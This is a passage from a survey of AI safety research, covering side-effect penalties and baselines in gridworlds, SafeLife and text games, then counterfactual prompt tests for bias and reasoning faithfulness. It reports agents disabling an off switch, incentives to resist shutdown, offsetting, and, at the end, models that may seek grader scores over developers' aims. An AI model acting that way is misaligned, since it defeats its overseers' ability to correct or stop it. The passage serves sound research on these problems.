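The penalty described earlier subtracts β × d(s, s′) from the task reward at each step, where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the deviation between them and β is the weight. The simplest d depends only on whether the agent could still return to s′, so it gives the same value for one broken vase as for a hundred. Researchers have proposed two finer measures, and a designer can combine either with any baseline.

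Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability, which measures how many other states the agent has put out of reach. If the agent needs N steps to get from s to some state x, the reachability R(s; x) is γᴺ, where γ is a number just below 1. If it can't get there at all, R(s; x) is 0. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states x:

d(s, s′) = average of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

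With γ set to 1, the measure depends only on whether each state is reachable, not on travel time. Suppose a room holds three vases, each intact or broken, which makes eight possible states. An agent that has broken nothing can reach all eight. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so the deviation is 0.5. The deviation rises to 0.75 after a second vase and 0.875 after the third. The penalty grows with the damage, but in this example each further vase adds half as much as the one before.

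Attainable utility, which Alexander Turner and two colleagues proposed, replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of other reward functions, and V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s if it pursued one of them. The deviation is the average change:

d(s, s′) = average of |V(s′) − V(s)|

If breaking a vase lowers the best attainable score for arranging flowers from 10 to 0 and doesn't affect two other goals, the deviation is 10/3, or about 3.3. As defined here, attainable utility also penalises gains in what the agent could achieve, whereas relative reachability penalises only losses. Krakovna and colleagues point out that either measure can count only losses or all changes, and they tested both versions of each.

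### Three baselines on two conveyor belts

In the sushi restaurant described earlier, a starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. Once the customer has eaten the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, and is penalised for this loss. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish, and still reach its goal in the same number of steps.

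The inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere. If the agent had done nothing since the start, the customer would still have eaten the dish, so the agent is not penalised for letting the customer eat it.

An inaction baseline causes a different problem when the task is to prevent something. In another test, the belt carries a vase that breaks if it falls off the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can collect its reward and then avoid further penalties by putting the vase back and letting it break, which is called offsetting.

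A stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its last action. The penalty for each change applies once, when the agent makes it, and undoing the change later doesn't cancel the penalty.

The table shows a simplified version of the vase belt. An untouched vase would break at step 3. The agent takes the vase off the belt at step 1, then either leaves it alone or puts it back at step 2. If the agent puts it back, it still breaks at step 3. For the first two baselines, the deviation is 1 when exactly one of the two vases, actual or baseline, is broken. For the stepwise baseline, it is 1 when the last action changes whether the vase will eventually break.

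| Baseline | After step 1, the agent | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | leaves the vase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting state | puts it back | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Inaction | leaves the vase | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Inaction | puts it back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
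| Stepwise inaction | puts it back | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Putting the vase back raises the total by 3 under the starting-state baseline, lowers it by 3 under the inaction baseline and raises it by 1 under the stepwise inaction baseline. The task, the agent and the vase are the same in all six rows.

The stepwise rows depend on looking ahead to what eventually happens to the vase. Without this, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later, the vase is still intact, as it would be if the agent had kept hold of it. By the time it lands, the agent's last action makes no difference, because the vase was already falling, so the agent is never penalised. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which simulates what follows if the agent does nothing more. The designer runs one rollout from the state after the drop and another from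 the state in which the agent kept hold of the vase. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalised when it lets go.

Rollouts can also penalise an agent for harm that would never happen. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans give the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout simulates the agent doing nothing after take-off, so it leaves out the agent's planned landing. They suggest simulating the agent's intended behaviour instead.

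### What happened in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares. Besides the two belts, they used a room in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer route by pushing it to the side, where it can still be moved. The table shows the results for relative reachability with γ = 0.99.

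| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi belt | Takes the dish | Good | Good |
| Vase belt | Good | Puts the vase back | Good |
| Box | Good | Good | Good |

Attainable utility gave much the same pattern. The simple measure of whether the agent could return to the baseline state failed the box test with every baseline, because both routes made returning impossible and so received the maximum penalty. It passed the sushi test with the starting state as the baseline, but only because the agent could never return to that state whatever it did, so the penalty was constant.

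These results are for well-tuned penalties. For each combination, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a measure of what the designer really wants. An engineer who had such a measure for a real task could train the agent on it and wouldn't need a penalty.

A fourth test gave the agent a way to disable its off switch, which would otherwise end the episode before it reached the goal. With the inaction baseline, versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalised only losses disabled the switch. Versions that also penalised gains left it alone, since staying switched on increases what the agent can do. But on the vase belt, penalising gains led to offsetting, because a rescued vase is a gain too. No version of either measure with the inaction baseline reliably passed both tests. Krakovna and colleagues did not run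 the stepwise baseline on the off-switch test, because their way of computing rollouts didn't work there.

### Attainable utility in a larger game

Gridworlds like these have perhaps dozens of states, whereas *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come alive or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells, but its reward did not depend on whether it left the green patterns alone.

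The penalty compared each action with doing nothing for one step. Learning many extra goals would have taken too long, so Turner and colleagues used one, which a small network generated from 100,000 steps of random exploration. They also tested a starting-state penalty that counted how many cells differed from their initial values. They scored side effects against an inaction baseline too, by comparing the green cells at the end with where those cells would have been if the game had run by itself.

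| Task | Side effects with attainable utility, as a share of those with no penalty | Reward with attainable utility, against no penalty | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Slightly higher | Few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
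| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward |

In the first three tasks nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so the starting state and the inaction state are the same, and the starting-state penalty measures almost exactly what the score does. In the last task, where new yellow cells appear at random, the starting-state agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. This agrees with the sushi result, though the world here is far more complicated.

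The attainable utility penalty reduced side effects in all four tasks, but by very different amounts. Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents in the same environments used for training. The agent became more cautious when the penalty weight was five times the default, and it stopped moving at still higher weights.

### Delayed effects or offsetting

The stepwise baseline performed best in the gridworlds, but none of those tasks required the agent to start something harmful and then stop it. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) uses the example of a car to show why this matters.

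The car has to drive along a straight road from A to B. It has to accelerate, after which it keeps rolling unless it brakes. Partway along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the car accelerates, the inaction rollout includes a collision with the pedestrian, so the agent is penalised for the collision immediately, whether or not it later stops. At the light, doing nothing means driving on, so the stepwise baseline now includes the collision.

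Suppose the measure scores the collision at 10, ignores everything else and counts gains as well as losses.

| At the red light | Stepwise inaction: accelerating | Stepwise inaction: at the light | Stepwise inaction: total | Inaction from the start, once the car has passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Brake, then go | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, braking adds 10 to the total penalty because it changes what was about to happen. If the measure counted only losses, both totals would be 10, and the agent would still have no reason to brake. With inaction from the start, the baseline is a world in which the car never left A and the pedestrian is alive, so the agent has a reason to brake.

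Braking here is a kind of offsetting, since it undoes the effect of accelerating. The designer wants the agent to undo that effect but not the rescue of the vase. According to Vika, the difference is whether the effect is part of the task. The task is to save the vase, whereas the danger to the pedestrian is a by-product of driving. The inaction baseline gives the agent an incentive to undo both effects, and the stepwise baseline removes that incentive.

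Vika prefers to fix this by using inaction from the start as the baseline and designing the task reward to protect the task's effects. The designer gives a reward of 1 at every step while the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. In the simplified example, a rescued vase then earns the agent 1 − β at each step after step 3 and a broken one earns 0, so the agent keeps the vase safe as long as β is below 1.

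Another fix is to restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. After the rescue, the baseline is a world where the vase is already safe, so putting it back counts as a deviation. The car earns nothing until it reaches B, so its baseline still starts at A. This works only when rewards are rare, because a reward at every step would restart the baseline at every step, making it the same as stepwise inaction.

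Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to relying on the task reward. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that occurs after the task is complete. Many tasks have no moment of completion and give reward bit by bit. An agent that keeps receiving reward as long as the vase is safe also has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved. They suggest drawing up a causal graph and letting the agent undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal, but this only works if the graph is available.

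How long ago a change was made also matters. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) accept short-term offsetting, such as closing a door after walking through it, but think reversing old changes could do severe harm, because people will have made decisions that depend on those changes. If an agent built a bridge ten years ago, a baseline of inaction from the start gives it a reason to demolish the bridge today. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited period and compares the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent could then offset within that period, and the penalty would miss effects that appear later.

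### When the comparison changes over time

In a comment on Vika's post, the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that the example shows that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent, or dynamically inconsistent. This means that an agent's later preferences conflict with its present ones, so it might accept a loss now to restrict what it can choose later. In the car example, the collision carries a penalty of 10 before the car moves off and no penalty once the car is rolling.

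The measure of harm changes here, but the agent's plans may not. A stepwise penalty depends only on the previous state and the action. An agent that adds up all its future rewards and penalties can therefore make a plan at A that includes hitting the pedestrian, and have no reason to abandon it at the light.

The inaction baseline can produce a more direct conflict if an engineer restarts the agent. Before the restart, the vase agent has a reason to let the vase break. Afterwards, the baseline starts from a world in which the vase has already been rescued, so the agent has a reason to protect it. An agent that foresaw the restart could gain by breaking the vase beforehand.

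Another commenter suggested comparing every option with the present state, since killing a pedestrian changes the world more than braking does. Turner liked the idea but warned that it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent could earn 10 on some other goal while it is running and 0 once it is off. Compared with the present, allowing a shutdown is a change of 10. If the baseline is instead doing nothing, and doing nothing leads to shutdown, then the penalty is 0 for allowing the shutdown and 10 for resisting it, provided the measure counts gains.

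The problem may depend on the details. In the off-switch gridworld, every agent with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone, even though the agents were running at the start. Krakovna and colleagues think this was probably because disabling the switch is irreversible.

### Future tasks

The penalties so far were chosen partly because they seemed reasonable and worked in gridworlds. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, tried to derive one from the assumption that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A broken vase, for example, is a problem because nobody can put flowers in it. They therefore gave the agent an extra reward for being able to carry out a randomly chosen future task, such as reaching a particular state.

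By itself, this reward brings back the incentive to interfere. An agent that takes food away from a hungry person keeps more future tasks possible, including all those that involve the food. Krakovna and colleagues define an agent as having an incentive to interfere if, when the task reward is set to zero, some behaviour earns more of the extra reward than the default behaviour does.

Their solution uses the baseline as a filter. They imagine a second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both agents then attempt the same future task. If the real one would need n steps and the imaginary one n′ steps, the extra reward for that task is

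γ to the power of max(n, n′)

If the person would have eaten the food by default, the imaginary agent can never complete a task that needs it. The real agent then gets zero reward for that task whatever it does, so it gains nothing by taking the food. If the vase would have survived by default, breaking it loses reward. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without randomness, no behaviour earns more of this reward than following the baseline policy. In such worlds the method creates the same incentives as the older relative reachability measure, so the proof also supports that measure.

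The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode, which are interference in the sushi column and side effects in the others. The vase in this experiment stands on the shortest path, not on a belt, and the puzzles involve collecting coins without trapping boxes against walls.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
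| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Neural network estimate, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Neural network estimate, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The choice of baseline affects only the results in the sushi column, as it should, because nothing in the other rooms changes by itself. The exact method ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, and the neural network that replaced it failed to prevent about a third of the side effects there.

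This paper also reverses the earlier recommendation of stepwise inaction. Krakovna and colleagues now advise running the baseline policy from the start. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door, which leaves it no further reason to close the door. The argument is convincing, but it rests on the example, since none of the test environments contained such a door.

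Randomness is harder to deal with. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a visitor enters a room and knocks over a vase. We want the agent to leave the visitor alone in those cases and not to break the vase in the other 90%. The baseline should therefore be what this particular visitor would have done, rather than an average over visitors. In a simulator, a designer can find this out by rerunning the world with the same random numbers. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

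### What should replace doing nothing

If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing. When the baseline is inaction, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Starting the baseline earlier doesn't help if the agent took over from a human while the car was moving. Shah and Krakovna discussed the separate question of whether people would accept inaction as the natural comparison.

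Researchers disagree about what the baseline is for. Krakovna and colleagues say it represents what happens by default, good or bad, and separates the agent's effects from everyone else's. If someone dies while the agent is switched off, the agent didn't cause the death. Lindner and colleagues say the baseline should be a safe policy, which would rule out a crash that the first account allows as a default. The first account is better for assigning responsibility. But a large enough penalty weight β makes an agent follow its baseline exactly, so the baseline's safety then matters a great deal.

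An engineer could write a safe policy by hand, such as following the road, but this takes expert knowledge and differs from task to task. Turner suggested training a less capable policy to show what should normally happen, then penalising the better agent for departing from it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) includes in its survey of earlier work a baseline used by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in which the agent always delegates to a human. With a human at the wheel, the baseline car stays on the road and the spilled coffee counts against the agent. The designer then has to predict what the human would have done, and the human's mistakes become part of the baseline.

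Marklund and colleagues use the value of a world in which nobody deploys the agent as their baseline. Anything below that value is harmful, but a robot that knocks over a vase has done harm without causing a catastrophe. To measure how serious the harm is, they add a second, much lower baseline, which is the value of a world whose history has nothing to do with human preferences. If the first world is worth 100 and the second 0, an agent that leaves the world at 99.9 has broken something, and one that leaves it at 20 has undone four fifths of what people had built up.

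### Calibrating the penalty and fixing the default in advance

Even a good baseline needs a suitable penalty weight, β. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be very narrow, so a designer who starts with a high value and lowers it in steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. In chaotic environments, where any action, even walking across a room, eventually changes the weather, no value may work. If the penalty can't distinguish a changed breeze from a hurricane, it either stops the agent from moving or permits both. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of two single histories, so that chance disturbances average out.

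*RLVP* (2026) penalises specific actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command, instead of comparing states of the world. Designers therefore have to list what the agent should avoid, which the original approach was meant to make unnecessary, and they still have to balance the penalty against the reward for the task. Agents trained with a penalty and no reward for completing the task learned to do nothing useful and had a success rate of zero in every run.

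Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is working. Several weaker models score each possible action a, as well as a cautious default action a₀. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

U(a) − λ × (sum of |q(a) − q(a₀)| over the weaker models)

where U is the main agent's estimate of how useful the action is, q is a weaker model's score, and λ plays the role of β. The structure comes from attainable utility, with the models' scores in place of the values of other goals. After each step,

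new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

where α is the rate of harmful actions the designer will tolerate, η controls the speed of adjustment, and in the simplest case the loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 otherwise. With α and η both at 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. One harmful action therefore balances nine harmless ones, which is how the rate settles at 10% or less. Overman and Bayati prove that this holds in the long run, even if the situations are chosen to be difficult.

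They tested the method with language models playing two text adventure games, in which players face choices such as whether to lie or steal. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
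| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |

The rates came close to the target, but the agent gave up nearly a quarter of its reward in the second game. The proof also assumes that the default action is harmless. The games offer no "do nothing" option, so Overman and Bayati used the action with the fewest ethical violations as the default. They counted only violations beyond that minimum as losses, which makes the default harmless by definition. The guarantee would fail on the winding road, where the default is a crash.

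A gridworld experiment compared an agent with a fixed weight to one with an adjustable weight as each crossed a field whose wildlife was dense in summer and sparse in winter. In summer, the fixed-weight agent did more harm (88 against 61) and also stood still for longer. In winter, it did less harm (33 against 55) but explored about half as many squares. Total harm was nearly equal, at 121 and 116, so the benefit of the adjustable weight was mainly that the agent was more cautious in summer, when there was more wildlife to harm.

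In a software engineering test with a 10% target, four ways of choosing the default action gave violation rates between 9.8% and 11.1%. The method adjusts λ until the violation rate matches the target, so the rates can be similar even if some defaults penalise the agent more strongly than others. The agent could still complete more tasks with one default than with another. Overman and Bayati also say that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

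These games and programming tasks are the least toy-like settings in which researchers have tested such penalties. In both, the system chooses from a short list of options at each step.

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats the default as a term in an insurance contract. Before an agent takes an action with outside consequences, it pays a toll:

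toll = estimated risk of the action − estimated risk of its safe default

The contract lists the defaults beforehand. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is recording the proposed deletion without carrying it out. The agent has a fixed budget for tolls. When an action's toll exceeds the remaining budget, the system blocks the action, substitutes the default or asks a human.

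Suppose sending an email carries a risk worth $5 and the default, saving a draft, carries a risk worth $1, so the toll for sending is $4. A company that could choose the default after seeing the price might choose a slightly shorter email with a risk worth $4.50 and pay only 50 cents. Fixing the default in advance prevents this. It also partly answers the worry, raised against the fifth view, that people will pick whichever comparison suits them.

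The toll is not the only correct penalty. Chen says that it depends on the chosen default, how the agent is expected to behave afterwards and the measure of risk. Someone still has to negotiate those terms. The method works best where a cautious version of the same action exists, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. A car halfway round a bend has no comparable option. Chen's results are also purely mathematical, with the experiments left to a companion paper.

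## Do behavioural tests detect the named factor or any change of wording?

The usual counterfactual evaluation, called counterfactual prompting, changes one factor in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and attributes any change in the answer to that factor. Like activation patching, it uses paired prompts, but it compares only the model's outputs. Auditors use it to look for bias in medical triage, pain treatment and other high-stakes decisions.

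Researchers also use behavioural tests to check whether a model's written reasoning reveals what moved its answer. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The tester adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and compares the model's answer with the one it gives without the hint. If the answer changes, the tester concludes that the hint mattered, and reasoning that never mentions the professor looks unfaithful.

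Both uses assume that a change of wording alone would not have changed the answer. Suppose 20% of answers change after a hint, but 14% also change after an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Most of the changes may then have nothing to do with the professor, and reasoning that doesn't mention the professor could be accurate. The direction of the changes helps show whether the hint caused them. If a question has four options, the model first chose A and the hint favours B, random changes would lead to B only about a third of the time, so if nearly all of them lead to B, the hint is the likely cause. This check doesn't work for a gender swap in a medical question, because the swap doesn't favour a particular answer.

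### Why one edit changes several things

Yang and colleagues argue that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, a term from epidemiology for an intervention that combines several changes. A tester can describe a patient as female by changing the pronouns, replacing "man" with "woman", or adding "gender: female" to the notes. Each edit also changes the grammar, the rhythm and how common the phrasing is, and the model may respond to any of these.

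The same problem arises in a trial of "exercise" in which some people swim and others lift weights. The effect of exercise is well defined only if swimming and lifting weights have the same effect, a condition that epidemiologists call treatment variation irrelevance. Yang and colleagues point out that language models often violate this condition. Gender then has no single effect on a model's answer, even though the tester knows exactly which words changed.

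Epidemiologists have three ways to handle a treatment whose versions may have different effects. They can narrow the treatment until the remaining versions all have the same effect, try many versions and check that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect over the versions. Yang and colleagues take the last approach and compare that average with the effect of harmless rewording.

### A paraphrase of matching length

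Their control edit is a paraphrase that changes as much text as the edit under test:

1. Measure the share of the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) that the gender swap changes.
2. Have another language model, GPT-5.2, reword the original prompt by the same amount without changing its meaning. It gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point.
3. Run the model under test on the original, the gender-swapped version and the paraphrase.
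4. For each prompt, calculate

excess change = change after the gender swap − change after the paraphrase

5. Test whether the average excess is greater than zero by more than chance would explain.

In one case, a gender swap changed one of 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense" in the description of an ache.

The baseline paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit being tested, because larger edits change models' answers more often. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore make the swap look harmless, while an extensive rewrite would look influential next to a light paraphrase.

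### What survived the comparison

On the medical exam questions described earlier, the smaller of two models changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase. If the two edits had the same effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 27% of the time. The larger model changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.038). So only the larger model shows evidence of a specific response to gender, even though it changed fewer answers overall. The excess over paraphrasing is only 1.4 points, about a fifth of the 7.4% the usual test would report.

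Yang and colleagues then re-examined MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient cases. Its creators had reported that changes to gender and style affected language models more than they affected human experts. For each case, the model answers questions about whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needs resources such as laboratory tests. The four edits swap the patient's gender, remove all signs of gender, add uncertain phrases such as "I think", or add colourful language such as exclamations.

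Four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. Because running many tests produces some false alarms, Yang and colleagues required a p-value below about 0.004 instead of the usual 0.05. Five tests met this standard. If no edit had any effect beyond the paraphrase's, we would expect about half a false alarm, so the five are probably not all chance. All five came from colourful language on the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, the share of answers that changed was 17 percentage points higher with colourful language than with the paraphrase. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

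A test this strict might miss everything, so they also tried it on an effect that was certain to exist. They swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase. Raising the patient's age by one year, which shouldn't affect the answer, gave no significant result on four of the five measures and a borderline one on the fifth. These checks show that the method can detect a very large effect and rarely reports one that isn't there. They give less evidence about whether it can detect a modest bias in 100 cases.

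### Small changes that flip rates miss

The flip rate, the share of answers that change, ignores any change that doesn't alter the final answer. If the model's probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "yes" and the flip rate records nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities for each prompt, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

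P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and M is their average. KL(P, M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over the possible answers. The JSD is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The fall from 95% to 85% gives a JSD of about 0.02, which is small, but the test can detect a difference from zero that size over many prompts.

In simulations with effects of known size, JSD detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. The difference was greatest on questions where nearly every patient got the same answer. The smaller model classified 99 of the 100 patients as needing resources, so hardly any answers could flip. However, JSD requires the model's probabilities, which testers can't get for some commercial models, including Claude.

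Neither measure shows the direction of a change. To measure direction, Yang and colleagues used short professional biographies of professors and nurses. They asked Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which of the two jobs each person had, then swapped the person's gender and asked again. For each biography they fitted

score after the swap − score after the paraphrase = β × d + noise

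The score is the log-odds of "professor" relative to "nurse", meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. A negative β therefore means that swaps to female shift the model towards "nurse" and swaps to male shift it towards "professor".

The estimated β was about −0.5, with an extremely small p-value. If the model had given "professor" a probability of 50%, a swap to female would have lowered it to about 38%. But the model was rarely that uncertain. Its scores typically varied by 15 to 20 units, so a shift of half a unit almost never changed the answer, and the flip rate was only 0.7 points higher than after a paraphrase. An auditor who looked only at flip rates could reasonably call the model unbiased. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the flip rate no longer detected the bias in the smaller Qwen3-8B, but the test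 of direction still did.

### What a null result leaves open

A directional test could also have changed one of their most striking null results. DiscrimEval is a set of decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request, in which auditors vary the person's age, race and gender. Yang and colleagues compared 14 profiles against a baseline profile, a white 60-year-old man, in 70 scenarios. In the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Yet none of the 14 profile changes had an effect significantly different from that of a paraphrase.

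All the tests behind that result measured how much the outputs changed or how often the answers agreed, not whether the changes consistently favoured one group. A made-up example with four scenarios shows why this matters.

| Edit | Changes in log-odds | Average size | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of race | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1 | +1 |
| Paraphrase | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1 | 0 |

A test that compares only the size of the changes finds no difference between these edits, but changing race favours one group every time and paraphrasing doesn't. Yang and colleagues explain that their regression doesn't fit DiscrimEval as well, because every profile is compared with the same reference person. A simpler test could still check whether the average change is larger after a demographic edit than after a paraphrase. Without such a test, their result shows that the model reacts strongly to rewording,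 but it doesn't rule out consistent discrimination.

The paraphrase can also be a poor control because it may alter the meaning. In a medical case, a small rewording can change how reliable the patient seems or which diagnosis is plausible. The control then includes the effects of a change in meaning, so the edit under test needs a larger effect to be distinguished from it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a null result means the effect is indistinguishable from the control, not necessarily absent.

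Matching the length is sometimes impractical too. The uncertain and colourful versions typically changed more than half of the tokens. Among the 196 most heavily edited cases, only 43 paraphrases came within half a point of the target, and the rest changed too little. The null results for uncertain language are more convincing given this shortfall, because even a weak control matched its effect. The shortfall weakens the case for the positive results on colourful language, although half of the colourful paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target.

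### Repeated sampling and irrelevant sentences

Yang and colleagues describe their paraphrase as "just one specific choice of null". The simplest alternative is to run the same prompt again unchanged. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. An edit should at least have a larger effect than a rerun.

To measure this, they drew 10 answers to each version of the MedPerturb prompts. The table counts how many of the six question-model pairs each edit significantly affected. For the paraphrase, a pair counts if the effect was significant on at least one of the five measures.

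| Edit | Compared with repeated sampling | Compared with a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Swap gender | 2 | 0 |
| Remove gender | 0 | 0 |
| Add uncertain language | 6 | 0 |
| Add colourful language | 6 | 2 |

Of the 14 effects that exceeded random variation, 12 disappeared when the control was a paraphrase. Part of the drop may come from a difference in measurement, since one test used sampled answers and the other mostly used probabilities. Yang and colleagues don't separate this from the effect of changing the control. Still, repeated sampling can't show whether a model is reacting to gender or to wording, because the wording never changes.

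Another option is to add an irrelevant sentence. For the medical cases, Yang and colleagues added "A family member came with me to the appointment." The gender edits still had no significant effect, but both style edits now looked influential, probably because they changed far more text than the added sentence did. The added sentence may also be relevant, since a patient who already has an appointment may be less able to manage at home.

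The choice between these controls determined whether one finding about race was significant. Yang and colleagues gave 50 cases of patients in pain to GPT-2 Large, an older model, and compared its decisions for Asian and white patients. With an irrelevant sentence as the control, the model was significantly less willing to treat Asian patients (β = −0.087, p < 0.001). With a paraphrase, the difference almost vanished (β = −0.004, p = 0.43). The paraphrase is the better control here because it matches the size of the edit, but reporting either result alone would mislead readers.

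### Trying several versions of the same edit

Karvonen and colleagues put more weight on checking that an effect holds across different versions of an edit. Their automated system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It usually gave the wrong range for the function's output because it treated "max" as the upper limit. When CHIVE renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the number of responses with this error fell from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30.

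Other names served as controls. "Upper" and "lower" also caused the error, whereas "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. If the model were reacting to any change of name, "upper" and "lower" should have suppressed it too. These controls give better evidence than a general paraphrase would, because the edits change the same words in the same places and differ only in whether the new names suggest a range.

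From each investigation, Karvonen and colleagues extract claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by at most 15. They then apply three filters:

- **Concreteness:** a language model grades how specific the proposed cause is. A vague pattern, such as a story's hero changing from Sarah to Anna after minor rewording, should fail.
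- **Reproducibility:** an AI agent repeats the experiment from a description of the edit, such as "change the athlete to a musician", rather than from its exact words. About 90% of claims pass.
- **Confounding:** a language model looks for edits that changed more than one thing, and again about 90% pass.

For Gemma, the number of claims fell from 4,433 to 1,294, partly because Karvonen and colleagues also balanced the numbers of true and false claims. The reproducibility filter directly addresses compound treatments, since an effect that depends on one wording should disappear when the agent writes its own version. It can't remove an accompanying change that every natural version shares, such as the change in a story's setting that usually comes with changing an athlete to a musician.

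These rules suit a search for large, clear causes but would work poorly for auditing bias, because the gender effect in the biographies changed so few answers that reporting it would count as a false claim.

### Two opposed conditions and no neutral one

Sometimes no neutral condition exists. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it thinks will earn a high score. An automated grader scores the model's answers during training, and a model that learns to seek high scores can look identical to one that shares its developers' aims.

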